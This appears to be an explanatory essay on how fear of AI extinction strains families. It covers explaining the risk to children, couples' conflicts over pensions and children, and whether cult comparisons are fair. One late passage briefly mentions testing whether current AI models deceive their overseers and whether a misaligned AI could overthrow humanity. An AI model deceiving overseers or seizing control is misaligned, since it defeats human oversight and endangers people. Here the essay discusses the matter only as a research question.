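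Good news about AI can be part of an honest answer. Karnal and Kreiter (2026), in *What We Tell Our Kids About AI*, warn that people absorbed in what might go wrong may stop noticing what is going right. A child who has heard that AI could kill everyone may not know that it also helps scientists look for medicines. Parents should not use good news to change the subject, though, because the child may conclude that they don't want to hear about the worry (opinion).

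A child who goes quiet may have understood everything or almost nothing. University of Oxford guidance for doctors who talk to sick children recommends giving information in small pieces, looking for signs that the child is ready for more, and asking what they have understood. A parent could ask, "How would you explain that to your friend?" If a ten-year-old replies that the computer at school might wake up angry, the parent can correct the mistake. The guidance also warns that a child's main concern may surprise adults. For example, a child may worry most about missing a party because of a hospital stay. A child who asks about AI may mostly want to know whether a parent will lose their job.

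It also helps if the child has another calm adult to talk to, such as an aunt or a teacher (inferred). The South African counsellors helped mothers choose such people, and children who are protecting a parent may say more to someone else.

### Teenagers

Many teenagers will have seen the argument online before a parent mentions it. They can reasonably expect to hear what a parent thinks and why, including the best reasons for doubt (opinion). Some teenagers with ill parents wanted to control how much they learned about the illness, so a parent can ask whether their teenager wants the details now, later or not at all (inferred).

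A parent who is lonely with the fear may start treating a thoughtful fifteen-year-old as an adult friend, especially if the teenager is the only person at home who finds AI interesting. They can discuss an article together, but the parent shouldn't come into the teenager's room at midnight to be comforted, because the teenager may start hiding their own fear to look after the parent (inferred). Parents should also be slow to say that exams or a career no longer matter, since the teenager will face most of the consequences if that prediction is wrong. One of Wise's friends suggests a gentler approach, which is to help children build a sense of themselves that doesn't depend on a future career.

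The next answer is also invented. A fifteen-year-old has seen the warnings from Anthropic's researchers and asked, "Do you actually think we're all going to die?"

> "I think there's a real chance that AI goes very badly, and sometimes that scares me. I could be wrong. People who have spent their careers on this disagree, and nobody knows how to work out the odds. I still expect you to need your exams, and I'm still saving for your driving lessons. When I'm worried I talk to my friends about it, so you don't have to look after me. What have you read? I can show you the arguments on both sides, or we can leave it for tonight."

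A parent should change any part of this that isn't true. Someone who hasn't talked to a friend, for example, should do so before claiming to have. If the teenager then asks for a number, refusing to give one could seem more alarming than the number itself. A parent with a p(doom) of 20% could say so, and add that it is a guess and that other well-informed people would say 1% or 90%. If the figure includes outcomes other than extinction, the parent could explain that too. If the other parent is less worried, the teenager can hear that view as well, and see that two people who love them can disagree about AI without either being foolish.

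## How does the fear strain couples?

Partners who disagree about AI extinction may have to decide together whether to pay into a pension, move house or have a child, whereas friends can disagree for years without having to settle anything. There appear to be no studies of couples who disagree about this risk, so the evidence comes from a few people's accounts of their own relationships and from research on couples who argued about other things.

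### A partner who isn't afraid

Someone posting anonymously on an internet forum asked whether to leave a partner for not sharing their fear of AI. The partner had an advanced technical degree. The poster had sent her essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone. She replied that the risk was no big deal, because good AIs would fight the bad ones and anything clever enough to cause trouble would see the benefits of cooperation. The poster still loved her but found these arguments shallow, and wasn't sure about staying with someone who didn't share a "concern for humanity's long-term future".

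One person who replied asked why it mattered so much that she agree. Couples don't need to agree on every factual question, though it helps if neither is planning a big change that the other would refuse. The same person asked whether the writer would be happy if she fully understood the worry but still didn't share it. If so, the writer could tell her about feelings and doubts as well as arguments. She had already judged the argument in an essay by Yudkowsky, but she couldn't learn from it how frightened the writer was.

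Another reply, which also recommended a checklist of the ways cults control their members, said that the writer had mistaken a fear for a value. Nothing in the post suggested that the partner didn't care about humanity's future. She had read a few articles and didn't believe that AI threatened it. Two people can likewise care equally about their home but disagree about whether the wiring is dangerous. The couple would have differed in their values if she had said that AI would probably kill everyone and that she didn't mind.

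Someone else guessed that the couple had already argued, and that the argument had left both too upset to reason well. This person added that someone can believe in the danger and reasonably decide not to dwell on it, because worrying would make them unhappy and change almost nothing.

One commenter suspected that the post was a parody of a very rational person seeking relationship advice. That may be true, and even if the post was sincere, it gives only one partner's side. The advice still makes sense for couples who really are in this position.

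### Pressing and retreating

Sending essays to a partner who doesn't want to read them can start a demand–withdraw pattern, in which one partner's demands and the other's withdrawal provoke each other. *The Role of Communication in Romantic Attachment and Relationship Satisfaction* defines demanding as asking for change, criticising or blaming, and withdrawing as staying silent, avoiding the argument or becoming distant.

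Suppose Helen reads about a new AI model and sends Dan an article while he is at work. He doesn't open it. At dinner she asks what he thought, and he says he has had a long day. She decides that he doesn't care and raises it again in bed, more sharply, so he starts staying downstairs until she is asleep. Each sees their own behavior as a response to the other's. *Avoidant Attachment, Withdrawal-Aggression Conflict Pattern, and Relationship Satisfaction* reports that therapists have seen this pattern in their clients, with one partner's silence provoking the other's criticism. The roles can also be reversed. Dan might keep telling Helen to stop reading about AI, and she might take her phone into another room.

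Communication researcher Paul Schrodt and his colleagues combined 74 studies of this pattern, with 14,255 participants. Couples who showed more of it tended to have worse relationships. The correlation was 0.42, which means the pattern accounts for about 18% of the differences in relationship quality between couples. It made little difference whether the husband or the wife made the demands. In TCU Magazine's *Understanding the Silent Treatment*, Schrodt calls the pattern "a real sign" that a relationship may be heading in an unhealthy direction.

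The correlation alone can't show how a relationship will change. Unhappy partners have more to complain about and more reason to avoid each other, as Schrodt's team acknowledged. Studies that followed couples over time have had mixed results. *The Demand/Withdraw Pattern of Communication as a Predictor of Marital Satisfaction* describes some in which couples with the pattern were unhappy but grew no unhappier, some in which satisfaction fell, and some in which it rose.

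Satisfaction may sometimes rise because pressing gets a problem fixed. If Helen presses Dan to do more housework and he does it, she has less to complain about. But Dan can't make AI safe. Even if he says he agrees with her, the next alarming news story could start the argument again. So the pattern may do more harm when the subject is AI, though none of these studies tested this.

### When a couple has to decide together

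Helen and Dan may never agree on the probability of extinction, but this becomes a practical problem only when they have to decide something together, such as how to spend shared money, where to live or whether to have a child. It helps to know whether they disagree about the danger or about what to do. When Helen says "You don't take this seriously", she may want Dan to believe her, or she may want to leave her job and live on his salary while she campaigns. He could agree with her about the danger and still not want her to leave her job.

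During the COVID-19 pandemic, couples who shared a home could disagree about how dangerous the virus was but still had to decide together who could visit. The review *Couples and parenting dynamics during Covid-19 pandemic* found inconsistent results on whether couples became less satisfied with each other. In one study, the change in satisfaction depended on whether people saw the pandemic as a source of conflict in their relationship.

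For *Relationship and Sexual Quality in the Wake of COVID-19* (2023), Rodrigues and Balzarini asked 153 people in the UK and the US how far they and their partner were "on the same page" about the virus. People who generally pursued pleasure and gains rated their relationship more highly when they and their partner agreed, while ratings from people who generally put safety first were about the same either way. Rodrigues and Balzarini suggest that a less worried partner may help a cautious person rethink the danger. That is possible, but they heard from only one person in each couple and measured caution with questions about people's sex lives. The study is better evidence that some couples can live with such a disagreement than that they benefit from it.

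A couple's quarrel about danger can partly be about how much one partner matters to the other. One person wrote to the advice column of Autostraddle, an online magazine for queer readers, because they feared that COVID might end their relationship of almost six years. Their partner would fly to New York for work and eat outdoors with friends, but would not fly anywhere for a holiday as a couple. The letter writer called this hypocritical and felt that friends and work came first.

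A reader thought the two probably agreed on how much risk to take and disagreed only on which activities to take it for. The reader suggested giving each activity a number of points and agreeing on a weekly limit. The letter writer could then ask to use some of the points on time together without asking to take more risk overall. A couple can't ration the risk of AI extinction like this, because nothing they do at home has much effect on it. But they could agree on how much money and how many evenings a week to give to the subject.

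### Should they save for retirement?

Partners can disagree widely about the risk and still want to do the same thing. Suppose a couple can spend a pound now or save it for retirement. If they live to spend the saved pound, it will bring them 1.5 times as much enjoyment as it would today. If AI kills everyone first, it will bring them nothing. Where *p* is the probability of extinction before they retire, a saved pound is worth on average:

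(1 − *p*) × 1.5

Saving pays if the result is more than 1, which means that *p* must be below one-third, or about 33%.

| Chance of extinction before retirement | Average value of £1 saved | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | £1.43 | Save |
| 20% | £1.20 | Save |
| 33% | £1.00 | Either |
| 50% | £0.75 | Spend |

If Dan's estimate is 5% and Helen's is 20%, both would save, so they can leave AI out of the discussion about their pension. If hers is 50%, they disagree, because their estimates fall on opposite sides of 33%. The size of the gap doesn't matter. Partners at 40% and 90% would both spend, although they are further apart than partners at 5% and 50%.

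The answer also depends on the figure of 1.5. If a saved pound were worth only 1.2 times as much in retirement, the break-even risk would fall to about 17%, and the partners at 5% and 20% would no longer agree. So a couple who seem to be arguing about AI may actually disagree about how much they value a comfortable old age.

Among other simplifications, the model treats every pound alike, although the first savings might keep a couple out of poverty at 80 while later ones pay for nicer holidays. A forum post called *How much money should we be saving for retirement?* proposes that people estimate the probability that AI will *not* have transformed the world by the time they retire, and save that percentage of what they would normally save. If the normal amount is £400 a month, someone who estimates 95% would save £380 and someone who estimates 50% would save £200. A couple can then negotiate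 over how much to save instead of whether to save at all. But the rule treats any transformation as a reason to save less, and people might survive one and still need money.

The couple might need their savings more than ever. *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* points out that money saved now could buy far better things after a transformation, or could be worthless. AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do almost anything a person can. The model also ignores that a couple can start spending their savings later if the danger grows, but can't get back money they have already spent. And Helen can't simply put her p(doom) into the formula if her estimate has no date or covers more than extinction. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50% this century might put it at 20% before they retire.

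Fear of catastrophe seems to go with saving less. Russett and Slemrod (1992), in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, found in 1990 telephone surveys that Americans who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving, even after allowing for many other differences between them. Slemrod (1990), in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, found the same pattern across 19 wealthy countries, but countries differ in so many ways that the fear may not have been the cause.

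Russett and Slemrod also cite a Gallup poll from the end of 1983, in which 52% of Americans thought a world war within ten years was at least as likely as not. No such war came, and anyone who had stopped saving because they expected one had less money afterwards. They may still have judged the odds correctly, but a partner may have to share the cost of that decision.

### Keeping up a normal life

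Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks AI is very likely to kill everyone if people build a sufficiently powerful version soon. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), he still advises readers to live fairly normally, which includes saving most of what they otherwise would, avoiding large debts other than a mortgage, and having children if they want them.

His main reason is that an ordinary future could still happen, and people who haven't prepared for one will be in trouble and will worry about it long before then. He thinks living as if there were no tomorrow is fun for a week or a month but then feels empty, so people who give up their future for it get little in return. They may also find it hard to admit a mistake once they have wrecked their finances. Some of his reasons apply especially to couples. He says that being ready for a normal future matters to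 the people who love you, and that people who stop living normally become less able to relate to others.

Mowshowitz also answers a complaint that worried partners may hear at home: "If you really believed this, you wouldn't be paying into a pension." If Helen thinks the world might end but doesn't know when, it makes sense for her both to save and to be afraid. The complaint would be fair if she were certain the world would end in 2030. Mowshowitz adds that employees of RAND, which planned American nuclear strategy, didn't save for retirement because they didn't expect to live that long, but one reader looked for a source and couldn't find one.

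The best argument against Mowshowitz's advice is that it relies heavily on a normal future being plausible. In 2023 he thought that AI might not improve much beyond its level at the time, or that regulation might keep it from changing much. AI has since gone far beyond that level. One commenter wanted to share the essay with someone newly frightened, but felt that this part no longer applied. Mowshowitz has said that he no longer fully endorses every detail and that the essay needs updating, though he stands by its core messages.

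If a normal future is unlikely, then spending ten years in a dull job for the sake of a pension could be a serious waste of the time left. Mowshowitz's warning about emptiness is a good argument against quitting work to throw parties, but a weak one against moving closer to elderly parents or working four days a week. He accepts modest changes like these, and suggests doing the most important things on a bucket list early. Couples may still disagree about how much change is modest. Dan may think they have compromised by living normally, while Helen may feel that normal life was what he wanted all along.

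Some people who expect AI to change everything soon balance that expectation with ordinary long-term plans. One who works on detecting dangerous pathogens expects serious changes within two to five years, yet saves for retirement and books dance gigs more than a year ahead. Another, quoted in *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, compared the change in their expectations to a terminal diagnosis. They sought counselling, and antidepressants helped. They still save for retirement, but also spend more freely and throw more parties for loved ones.

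### Having children

A couple who disagree about how much to pay into a pension can settle on an amount in between, but they have no such compromise when they disagree about having a child. They can put off the decision, but waiting is harder on an older partner, and they may wait until it is too late.

Two partners could both put the risk of extinction at 30% and still disagree about having children, because they differ on whether a short life would be worth giving to someone. Mowshowitz thinks extinction is likely but still recommends having children, because he would rather live briefly than never exist. One of his readers won't have children because they might die young. Another is afraid that a powerful AI could make people suffer terribly instead of killing them. The partners' disagreement would be about values, unlike the one in the anonymous post, so reading more about AI wouldn't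 resolve it.

Research on climate change shows that fear for the future can affect people's plans to have children. The review *From conception to care* links greater climate concern with less desire to have children, particularly in European studies. *Pregnancy intentions of young women in Canada* reports interviews with seven women aged 18 to 25. Six said that climate change had affected or might affect their decision, and two of them had ruled out children because of it. One of those two said she might reconsider if governments around the world enforced new climate policies. But these findings concern individuals, and there appear to be no studies of couples in which one partner wants a child and the other refuses because of the climate.

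Someone who gives AI as a reason not to have children may have other reasons too. In *Maybe Baby* (Oliver, 2026), a couple who would be happy never to have grandchildren list AI alongside war, pandemics, climate change and the cost of housing. When Oliver talks to people who think the world is too risky for children, he sometimes finds more personal reasons behind that view, such as an unhappy childhood or a shortage of money. A partner who spends months rebutting arguments about AI could miss these. But it would be just as wrong to assume that the fear of AI must be a cover for something else.

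One of Mowshowitz's readers, aged 34, had discussed having children with an older partner. They would not be ready for at least three years, which already made biological children unlikely, and AI made them less likely still. But the couple had become more open to adoption. Adopting would avoid one objection to having children, because an adopted child already exists and will face the danger whatever the couple decides.

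The film director Daniel Roher and his wife, Caroline, learned that they were expecting a baby around the time he began a documentary about AI in 2023. Ostrovsky (2026), in *I Have This Baby on the Way. Are We Doomed?*, describes how the couple became the centre of the film. According to Screen Daily, one interviewee told Roher that having a child now might be a bad idea. Caroline worried that he was becoming too depressed, and the film turned to people who were more hopeful. Reeling Reviews' *The AI Doc* recounts that he later seemed ready to end with footage of babies. Caroline asked whether he really meant to finish on a "Kumbaya" moment, and he added a section urging people to campaign for regulation. In the film, which was edited to tell a story, Caroline wanted her husband to be less miserable but not to pretend that everything would be fine.

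## Why are people who warn of AI extinction compared to cult members, and is it fair?

Three days after Jacob Coxon's warning, Issues & Insights' editorial *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) placed it in a long line of failed predictions of disaster. Dreaming Against The Machine's podcast episode *The AI Doom Sex Cult* (2026) followed in October. Therapists told Luisa Rodriguez that some families also compare people who warn of AI extinction to cult members.

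Someone who calls a relative's fear of AI cultish may mean that the belief is false, that the group behind it controls its members, or that the relative is bullying people into agreeing. These are separate claims, and a family is well placed to judge only the last.

There appear to be no studies of how people judge someone who warns about AI. The experiments below are about vegetarians, feminists and environmentalists, and the rest of the evidence comes from the history of failed prophecies and from essays by critics and campaigners.

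### Why it sounds like preaching

One reader of the Swedish academic's essay about his friends' kindness shared his worry, but told him that from the outside it looks a lot like evangelism. An evangelist fears for everybody's immortal soul, blames powerful unseen forces, and thinks people must convert. Someone who warns about superintelligence similarly fears for everybody's life, blames a machine that nobody has built yet, and seems to need everyone to agree. Most people who meet an evangelist from another religion are sympathetic but don't take the worldview seriously, and they become less kind if he keeps at it. The academic's friends had treated him in much the same way.

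The reader also thought that this belief, like a religion, can take over a person's other values, which puts off people who avoid religion for that reason. The academic agreed that it is best to avoid utopian talk about humanity's distant future. He used to care a lot about that future, but now worries mainly about whether he, the people he loves and the other eight billion will live to see the 2030s and 2040s.

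In many religions a woman's salvation depends on what she herself believes, so a brother who loves her has a strong reason to keep trying to convert her. But her opinion of AI barely changes her chance of dying from it, because that depends on whether governments and companies prevent a catastrophe. She could vote or campaign, but so could millions of other people. Her brother therefore has less reason than an evangelist to keep pressing her in particular, and pressing may provoke reactance, the resistance people feel when someone pushes them.

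### Feeling judged

A warning can also sound like an accusation. Minson and Monin (2011) studied this in *Do-Gooder Derogation* by asking meat-eating students what they thought of vegetarians.

In the first study, 47 students wrote down three words they associated with vegetarians. Nearly half gave at least one negative word, such as "preachy", "self-righteous" or "crazy". The students also rated people's morality on a scale from −3 to +3. On average they gave themselves 1.60, but guessed that a vegetarian who saw their meals would give them −0.47. They rated vegetarians only 0.32 points more moral than meat-eaters, but expected vegetarians to put the gap at 2.89. Students who expected more disapproval tended to choose more negative words (a correlation of −0.52).

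That correlation could mean that people who already dislike vegetarians imagine them to be smug. So in a second study, Minson and Monin randomly divided 255 students into two groups. One group thought about how vegetarians would judge them, without hearing from any, and then rated vegetarians. The other group did the ratings first. Thinking about being judged made the ratings harsher, but only by about a third of a standard deviation (3.79 against 3.62 on a seven-point scale).

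The students also overestimated the disapproval. In a follow-up with 67 people, 24 of them vegetarians, meat-eaters expected a morality rating of −1.14 from vegetarians. The vegetarians gave them −0.33, which is still slightly disapproving.

People have less obvious reason to feel reproached by someone's fear of AI than by a vegetarian's choice of dinner, because few of them are doing anything that makes the danger worse. But a man who has just booked a cruise may hear "we might not have ten years" as criticism of how he spends his time. A sister who works for an AI company has more reason to feel accused. And some speakers do reproach people, as the academic did when he told friends that they had as much reason as he did to work on the problem.

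The second study also had a mildly hopeful result. When asked at the end about eating meat, students who had rated vegetarians after thinking about being judged were slightly less in favour of it than students who had rated them beforehand and so couldn't criticise them after feeling judged (4.92 against 5.15 on a seven-point scale). Minson and Monin suggest that people who have already criticised the person making an argument may feel less need to reject the argument itself. They did not predict this result, and it may not hold up, but a cousin who jokes about killer robots at dinner may still have taken in some of what he heard.

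### Looking like an activist

People may also reject a message because they don't want to resemble the person delivering it. Nadia Bashir, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, and her colleagues tested this in five experiments published in 2013. In one of three earlier pilot studies, 228 Americans described typical feminists and environmentalists in overwhelmingly negative terms, according to Salon's *Study: Everyone hates environmentalists and feminists* (2013). "Man-hating" and "tree-hugger" were among the most common terms.

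In one experiment, 140 Americans read an article about climate change and the need to live more sustainably. The researchers told a third of them that the writer held rallies outside chemical research laboratories, and another third that he organised social events to raise money for environmental groups. The rest read nothing about activism. Those told about the rallies felt less motivated to recycle or take similar steps than either of the other groups. The fundraiser was also an activist, so activism alone did not put readers off.

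*Activists have an image problem, say social psychologists* (Jarrett, 2014) describes a similar experiment in which students read an article about obstacles that women face. Students who thought the writer went to rallies tended to see her as militant and eccentric, and this seemed to explain why they were less inclined to support women's rights initiatives. In the environmental experiment, readers also didn't want to associate with the writer.

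These readers were judging a stranger from a line or two, and they reported what they intended to do, not what they later did. A mother knows far more about her son. She won't see him as a stereotype after one conversation about AI if he has always been sensible with money and kind to his grandmother, though she may judge him by his earlier causes if this is his fourth in five years.

Stereotypes of activists vary, and some are positive, according to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Other researchers found that people saw environmental activists as less warm than other people but no less competent. A listener may likewise think a speaker is well informed about AI and still dread their company.

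Activists misjudge other people too. In PsyPost's *Study finds activists perceive non-activists as selfish and psychologically distant* (2020), the researcher Kutlaca warned that activists who see their audience as selfish and distant are less likely to have a successful conversation. Kutlaca had not studied face-to-face conversations, and thought that meeting might give each side a fairer view of the other. Families have an advantage because most people who raise the subject have plenty of evidence that their parents aren't selfish.

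### How campaigners explain it

PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, argues in *The difficult psychology of existential risk* that people dismiss warnings of extinction because they are upsetting. The warnings contradict things that most people believe, such as that somebody sensible is in charge and that their children will grow old. In this account, people look for another reason why scientists would issue such warnings. They may decide that AI companies are hyping their products or that the people giving the warnings belong to a cult, since either idea is more comforting than a real danger.

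PauseAI admits that the cult explanation seems to fit, because people in AI safety are often passionate and use a lot of jargon. It responds that they are a large and varied group with no single leader, no rituals and no dogma. It also concedes that everyone who has predicted the end of the world has so far been wrong, and asks supporters not to be too hard on people who see AI as one more doomsday prediction.

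Some listeners probably do turn away because the idea frightens them, but PauseAI offers no evidence about how many. Its explanation also fits every possible reaction, since a listener who agrees has faced the truth and one who disagrees is in denial. The philosophy professor who raised objections about moral truth was not obviously frightened. Telling someone like him that he is in denial is likely to make him more suspicious of a cult, because he will notice that no objection could count.

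### What is a high-control group?

In everyday speech, "cult" is mostly an insult for a group with strange beliefs. Many scholars of religion avoid the word for that reason and prefer "new religious movement", which implies nothing about whether a group does harm. Counsellors and former members often speak of a high-control group, meaning one that governs much of its members' lives, including whom they see and how they spend their money, and makes it hard to leave. This definition doesn't depend on what the group believes, so a group whose beliefs are true could still meet it.

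The sociologist John Lofland coined the phrase "doomsday cult" in a 1966 study of the Unification Church in the United States. Steven Hassan joined the same church in the 1970s, left it, and became a counsellor who helps people leave such groups. His BITE model describes how a controlling group may try to manage its members' behaviour, information, thoughts and emotions.

| What the group controls | Examples |
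|---|---|
| Behaviour | Deciding where members live, how much they sleep or whom they see |
| Information | Lying to members, or discouraging them from reading critics and talking to people who have left |
| Thought | Teaching that everything is good or evil, or using stock phrases to shut down doubts |
| Emotion | Making members feel guilty, or terrified of what will happen if they leave |

Someone advised the anonymous poster, who was thinking of leaving a partner over AI, to check their own plans against this model and not to make an important relationship depend on the other person accepting a group's beliefs.

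Many sociologists reject the idea, often associated with such models, that a group can take over a recruit's mind. In studies of movements like the Unification Church, they found that most people who attended introductory events never joined, and that many of those who did later left voluntarily. Hassan also drew heavily on his own experience and that of other former members, who may have had a worse time than those who stayed or drifted away. There is also no agreed score at which a group becomes dangerous. Armies decide when recruits sleep and convents restrict visitors without necessarily being abusive.

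The emotional part is particularly hard to apply to warnings about AI, because anyone who describes a serious danger frightens people, including a doctor explaining a tumour. Fear becomes a means of control when someone uses it to stop a person from asking questions, seeing friends or leaving.

### The case for the comparison

Critics usually have the rationalists in mind, a community that grew up online around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing and the forum LessWrong. Its members try to correct biases in human thinking, and many worry about AI. *Rationalists* (Kleske, 2026) describes the community as a mixture of probability theory, apocalyptic prophecy, communal living and self-improvement workshops, and traces the ideas behind OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind to it.

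Like many religious prophecies, the prediction of AI extinction comes with a possible paradise as well as a catastrophe. Yudkowsky told Sigal Samuel, who wrote *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview* (2025) for Vox, that superintelligence is humanity's only hope of eventually colonising the galaxies. One critic who knows the community well argues that its writing allows only two outcomes, heaven or hell, and that the community's real enemy has always been death. An essay from the Social Science Research Council treats the AI apocalypse as no different from earlier ones, and as more interesting for the ancient anxieties it expresses than as a guide to policy. But an ancient fear can still be justified, as with the fear of plagues, which have killed millions.

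Religion News Service points out that predicting the end of the world can be reassuring. For some Christians, it demonstrates God's power and puts them on the winning side. People who build AI while warning about it may feel something similar if they conclude that they are the right people to control it. That might describe a company founder, but not most of the lonely people who wrote about telling their families.

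Insularity is a more serious charge. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Duncan (2026) accuses the community of having incubated "salvation stories" and "abusive experiments". A Chinese translation of his essay describes a ceremony about humanity's possible extinction that filled a Berkeley concert hall with nearly 500 people in December 2025. There was a band and a choir of 28, and the chandeliers went out one by one. The ceremony sounds no more sinister than a candlelit service for the war dead, but it shows that PauseAI's claim of no rituals is wrong about some of the people who warn of extinction. Many others have never attended anything like it.

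The same translation contains more serious allegations. It reports accusations that the Center for Applied Rationality, known for its workshops, subjected people to psychological control. It links the Zizians, a violent splinter group, to at least six killings. It also describes a social world in which work, friendship and sex overlap so much that refusing someone can mean losing everybody. The people who assess AI's dangers and the people they assess belong to the same circle of forty or fifty acquaintances. If these accounts are right, parts of the community have harmed their members. But a daughter who reads LessWrong at home in Leeds is in a very different position from one who lives and works with other rationalists in Berkeley.

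Outsiders also notice the jargon. Arc calls Yudkowsky's style "opaque and jargon-soaked" and mentions the millions of words of fan fiction he wrote to explain his worldview. A grandfather who hears "p(doom)" for the first time over lunch may reasonably wonder what kind of group his grandson has joined. People who accept the argument also sometimes reorganise their lives around it, like the American who gave almost every free hour to AI papers and podcasts. Medical students and new parents make changes as large as these, but their families understand the reason for them.

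### The case against it

Some of the best-known people who take the risk seriously came to that view outside this community. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were eminent AI researchers long before they spoke about extinction. Bengio said in an interview quoted by PauseAI that he hadn't wanted to think about the danger, because it is hard to accept that decades of your own work might threaten humanity. The belief offered him so little comfort that "recruit" seems the wrong word for him. Hinton's and Bengio's support is a reason to consider the argument, but it isn't evidence that rationalist groups treat their members well.

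People who worry about AI also disagree in public about matters that a high-control group would settle for its members. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, told Samuel that the chance of extinction was above 95%. Evan Hubinger's estimate started at 10%, and he works at a company that Soares would like to stop. *More Was Possible*, Asterisk's review of the book, points out that many people who joined the field later never accepted the pair's basic outlook. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes the book for relying on parables and for giving one of its three parts to a story about an imaginary AI called Sable, where readers would expect evidence. That criticism appeared on effective altruism's own forum, where the people most likely to admire the book could read it.

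People in AI safety can argue openly about whether the risk of extinction is 10% or 90% and still be cool towards someone who puts it at one in a million. Someone raising the subject with family could ask themselves when they last heard a friend in AI safety say the whole idea was mistaken, and whether that friend was still invited to things afterwards.

Evidence can also change at least part of the argument. Lawfare lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Researchers can already test whether current models deceive their overseers, and the results should change people's estimates of the risk. But the only way to test whether a superintelligence would kill everyone is to build one. So calling the belief unfalsifiable is fair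 only if no result could reassure the person who holds it. A relative can find out by asking what would make that person less afraid.

Despite her essay's title, Samuel does not criticize only those who expect doom. She compares the debate to the drawing that can look like either a rabbit or a duck. The arguments of Yudkowsky and Soares alarmed her until she read people who think AI is a normal technology, like electricity, and found them compelling too. She has a background in philosophy and can usually weigh two arguments against each other, but she struggled to take both of these seriously at once. Each was a "totalizing" worldview, whose assumptions, evidence and values support one another so well that a faulty part is hard to spot. A father who is sure that society will adapt, because it always has, may therefore be seeing the question through only one of these worldviews.

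### What happens when a prophecy fails

The most famous study of a failed doomsday prediction seemed to show that believers can't learn from the failure. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, announced that aliens had warned her of a great flood on 21 December and would rescue her followers by flying saucer the day before. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined her group with several paid observers, all pretending to believe. No saucer came. Early on the 21st, Martin said she had received a message that the flood was off because the group had spread so much light. According to the psychologists' book, *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the followers then became more convinced than ever and began looking for converts. The book explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that the facts contradict.

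Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, concluded from archival material that the central story, in which believers preached harder after their prophecy failed, was false. The material included Festinger's own papers, which Bunk reports were sealed until early 2025. The group had been seeking converts well before the flood date. One leading member, the doctor Charles Laughead, sent out two press releases and lost his job at a university health centre after trying to convert student patients. After the flood date passed, Martin recanted and the group fell apart. If Kelly is right, the case gives families no reason to expect that a relative who fears extinction by 2030 will preach harder in 2031.

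The psychologists had also interfered. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority, and one observer pretended to receive psychic messages. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* adds that the researchers and their observers made up a third of the group.

Kelly points to other groups that did not behave as Festinger predicted. Failed predictions left a Baha'i group smaller and less enthusiastic, and Jehovah's Witnesses recruited less after theirs. Kelly thinks scholars have overlooked many of the groups that collapsed, because surviving groups are easier to find and study.

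The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly focuses too narrowly on recruitment. Martin and the Laugheads gave up the flood prediction, but their belief in UFOs deepened, and Martin later took the name Sister Thedra and claimed to channel both aliens and Jesus. Someone who predicted extinction by 2030 might similarly give up the date and keep the fear. That could be reasonable if the argument never depended on the date, but less so if they had been as certain of the date as of everything else and then picked a new one with the same certainty.

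LessWrong users discussed the paper in a thread with the same title, *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*. The person who shared it pointed out that Yudkowsky had relied on the old study in an essay about how groups become more extreme. Another user noticed that, if Kelly is right, the psychologists did just what their theory said believers would do and spread their prediction after it failed, but also suspected Kelly of overselling the case. Members of a high-control group would not usually discuss their founder's mistakes like this.

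Believing a doomsday prophecy can hurt a family even before the prophecy fails. Harold Camping, an American radio preacher, told his followers that Judgement Day would come on 21 May 2011, and when it didn't, he moved the end of the world to October. By May, some had already given up jobs or spent their savings. Changing their minds afterwards could not bring the money back, so it makes sense to ask what a frightened relative is planning to do, as well as what they believe.

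Outsiders can do harm too. According to the 1956 book, Martin fled Chicago because people threatened to commit her to a mental hospital, and the Laugheads had to fight accusations of insanity to keep custody of their children. A family that treats a relative's strange belief as madness can frighten that person into hiding it.

The Issues & Insights editorial also relies on failed prophecies. It compares Coxon's warning with Paul Ehrlich's 1970 forecast of mass starvation within ten years and Jimmy Carter's 1977 warning about running out of oil. Ehrlich was wrong. Carter, however, said that the world *could* use up its known reserves, and people went on to find more. Coxon also wrote "could". A warning about what might happen isn't wrong just because the worst didn't occur, although a person who constantly issues such warnings deserves less attention each time.

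The fear that technology will destroy civilisation is about a century old. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) dates it to the years just after the First World War, when almost every Western thinker suddenly seemed to worry that increasingly powerful weapons would kill everyone. That hasn't happened so far, but if a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to confirm it. Everyone who hears such a prediction therefore lives in a world where all the earlier ones failed, even if some of them were close to right.

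### What can a relative see at home?

Even when applied to Martin's group, the word "cult" covered several different things. The group's belief was false, but it did not have a firm hold on everyone, since some followers got tired of waiting for the aliens and left. Laughead abused his position as a doctor by pressing his beliefs on patients, and this would have been an abuse even if the flood had come.

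The same separation helps with AI, because a community can treat its members badly and still be right about the technology. This matters when judging Dreaming Against The Machine, which promises to show where the doom narrative comes from and why nobody should take it seriously. Duncan criticises the rationalists harshly, but he allows that Coxon may be sincere, and he wants independent checks on AI companies. Even if Hinton is right about the danger, that doesn't excuse a husband who stops his wife from seeing her sceptical friends.

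Relatives who worry that a group is controlling the person warning them can ask whether he has friends outside it, who pays his rent, and whether he would still have somewhere to live if he told his housemates he had stopped believing in the danger. Someone whose job, home and friendships all depend on the same few people would find it hard to leave, even if nobody had planned it that way.

It is easier to see whether the speaker is coercing other people. The table lists signs of this in a household, adapted from the BITE model. Nobody has tested these signs with people who fear AI, so they are a matter of judgement.

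| Situation | Strong conviction | Coercion |
|---|---|---|
| Someone disagrees | Argues back, then lets it go | Insults or punishes them until they give in |
| Someone wants to change the subject | Agrees, perhaps grumpily | Follows them to another room, or wakes them to continue |
| Money | Gives away their own, and discusses the rest | Empties a joint account in secret |
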